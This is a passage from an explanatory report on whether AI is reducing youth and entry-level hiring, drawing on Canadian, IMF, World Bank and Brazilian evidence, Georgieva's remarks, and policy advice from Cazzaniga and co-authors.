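Canada fits less well. A Statistics Canada study, which Head Topics reported in November 2026, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause, such as a generally weak job market. This does not rule out an effect of AI in Canada, but it is a good reason not to blame AI for every fall in youth hiring elsewhere. The French comparison between more and less exposed occupations is more informative than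 a fall in youth hiring alone would be.

According to Georgieva, IMF research found that employer demand in Asia and the Pacific had fallen by about 10 percent in highly exposed occupations but had grown for workers who can use AI. The World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* reports similar growth in that region, where the share of job postings related to AI rose from 2.9 to 6.5 percent between January 2023 and March 2025. These new jobs could replace some of the jobs that used to lead to better ones, but only if employers hire beginners for them.

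Georgieva's statements in October 2026 are hard to reconcile. She wrote in the IMF's blog that there was no apparent impact on the job market so far. Days earlier in Bangkok, she had called AI's effect on work a "slow-moving tsunami" whose consequences were already becoming visible in advanced economies, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). She may have meant total employment in the blog and young applicants in Bangkok. Fore (2026), in *IMF chief warns AI’s ‘slow-moving tsunami’ is coming*, reports that her example was young people who end up as baristas without wanting that as a career. In the job-moves paper's terms, that would be a downward move, from the work a graduate trained for to a job with low exposure.

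Human Resources Online, summarizing research on developing countries, describes a possible "white-collar bypass", in which the office jobs that once helped people, especially women, into decent work do not fully appear. The Brazilian results make this more worrying, because non-graduates there already struggle to stay in office work.

These findings all concern whether young people get hired, and most compare occupations by exposure alone. The stepping-stone argument leads to a narrower prediction, that entry-level hiring will fall mainly in at-risk jobs and hold up better in assisted ones. It also implies that people who miss a first job in 2025 will be less likely to hold a senior one in 2035, which will take years to test.

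### What do Cazzaniga and the co-authors recommend?

Cazzaniga has no known solo work on AI and jobs, so any views on record are shared with co-authors. The most accessible statement of them is the article "How will AI impact jobs in emerging and developing economies?", which VoxDev published on March 20, 2025. Cazzaniga wrote it with the same four co-authors as the exposure paper, Carlo Pizzinelli, Augustus J. Panton, Longji Li and Marina M. Tavares, and VoxDev's author pages for all four list it. The article begins by contrasting hopes that AI will raise productivity with fears that it will displace many workers.

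The job-moves paper gives more specific policy advice. Cazzaniga, Pizzinelli, Rockall and Tavares want governments to target help by both age and education, because an average for all graduates hides the risk to those just starting out. They also want policy to help people leave shrinking occupations before they lose their jobs, as well as limit their loss of income afterward. Their results support this, since workers who passed through unemployment lost more pay and, in Brazil, were much more likely to end up in informal work. But the paper doesn't test any training program or subsidy, so it doesn't show which kind of help would work.
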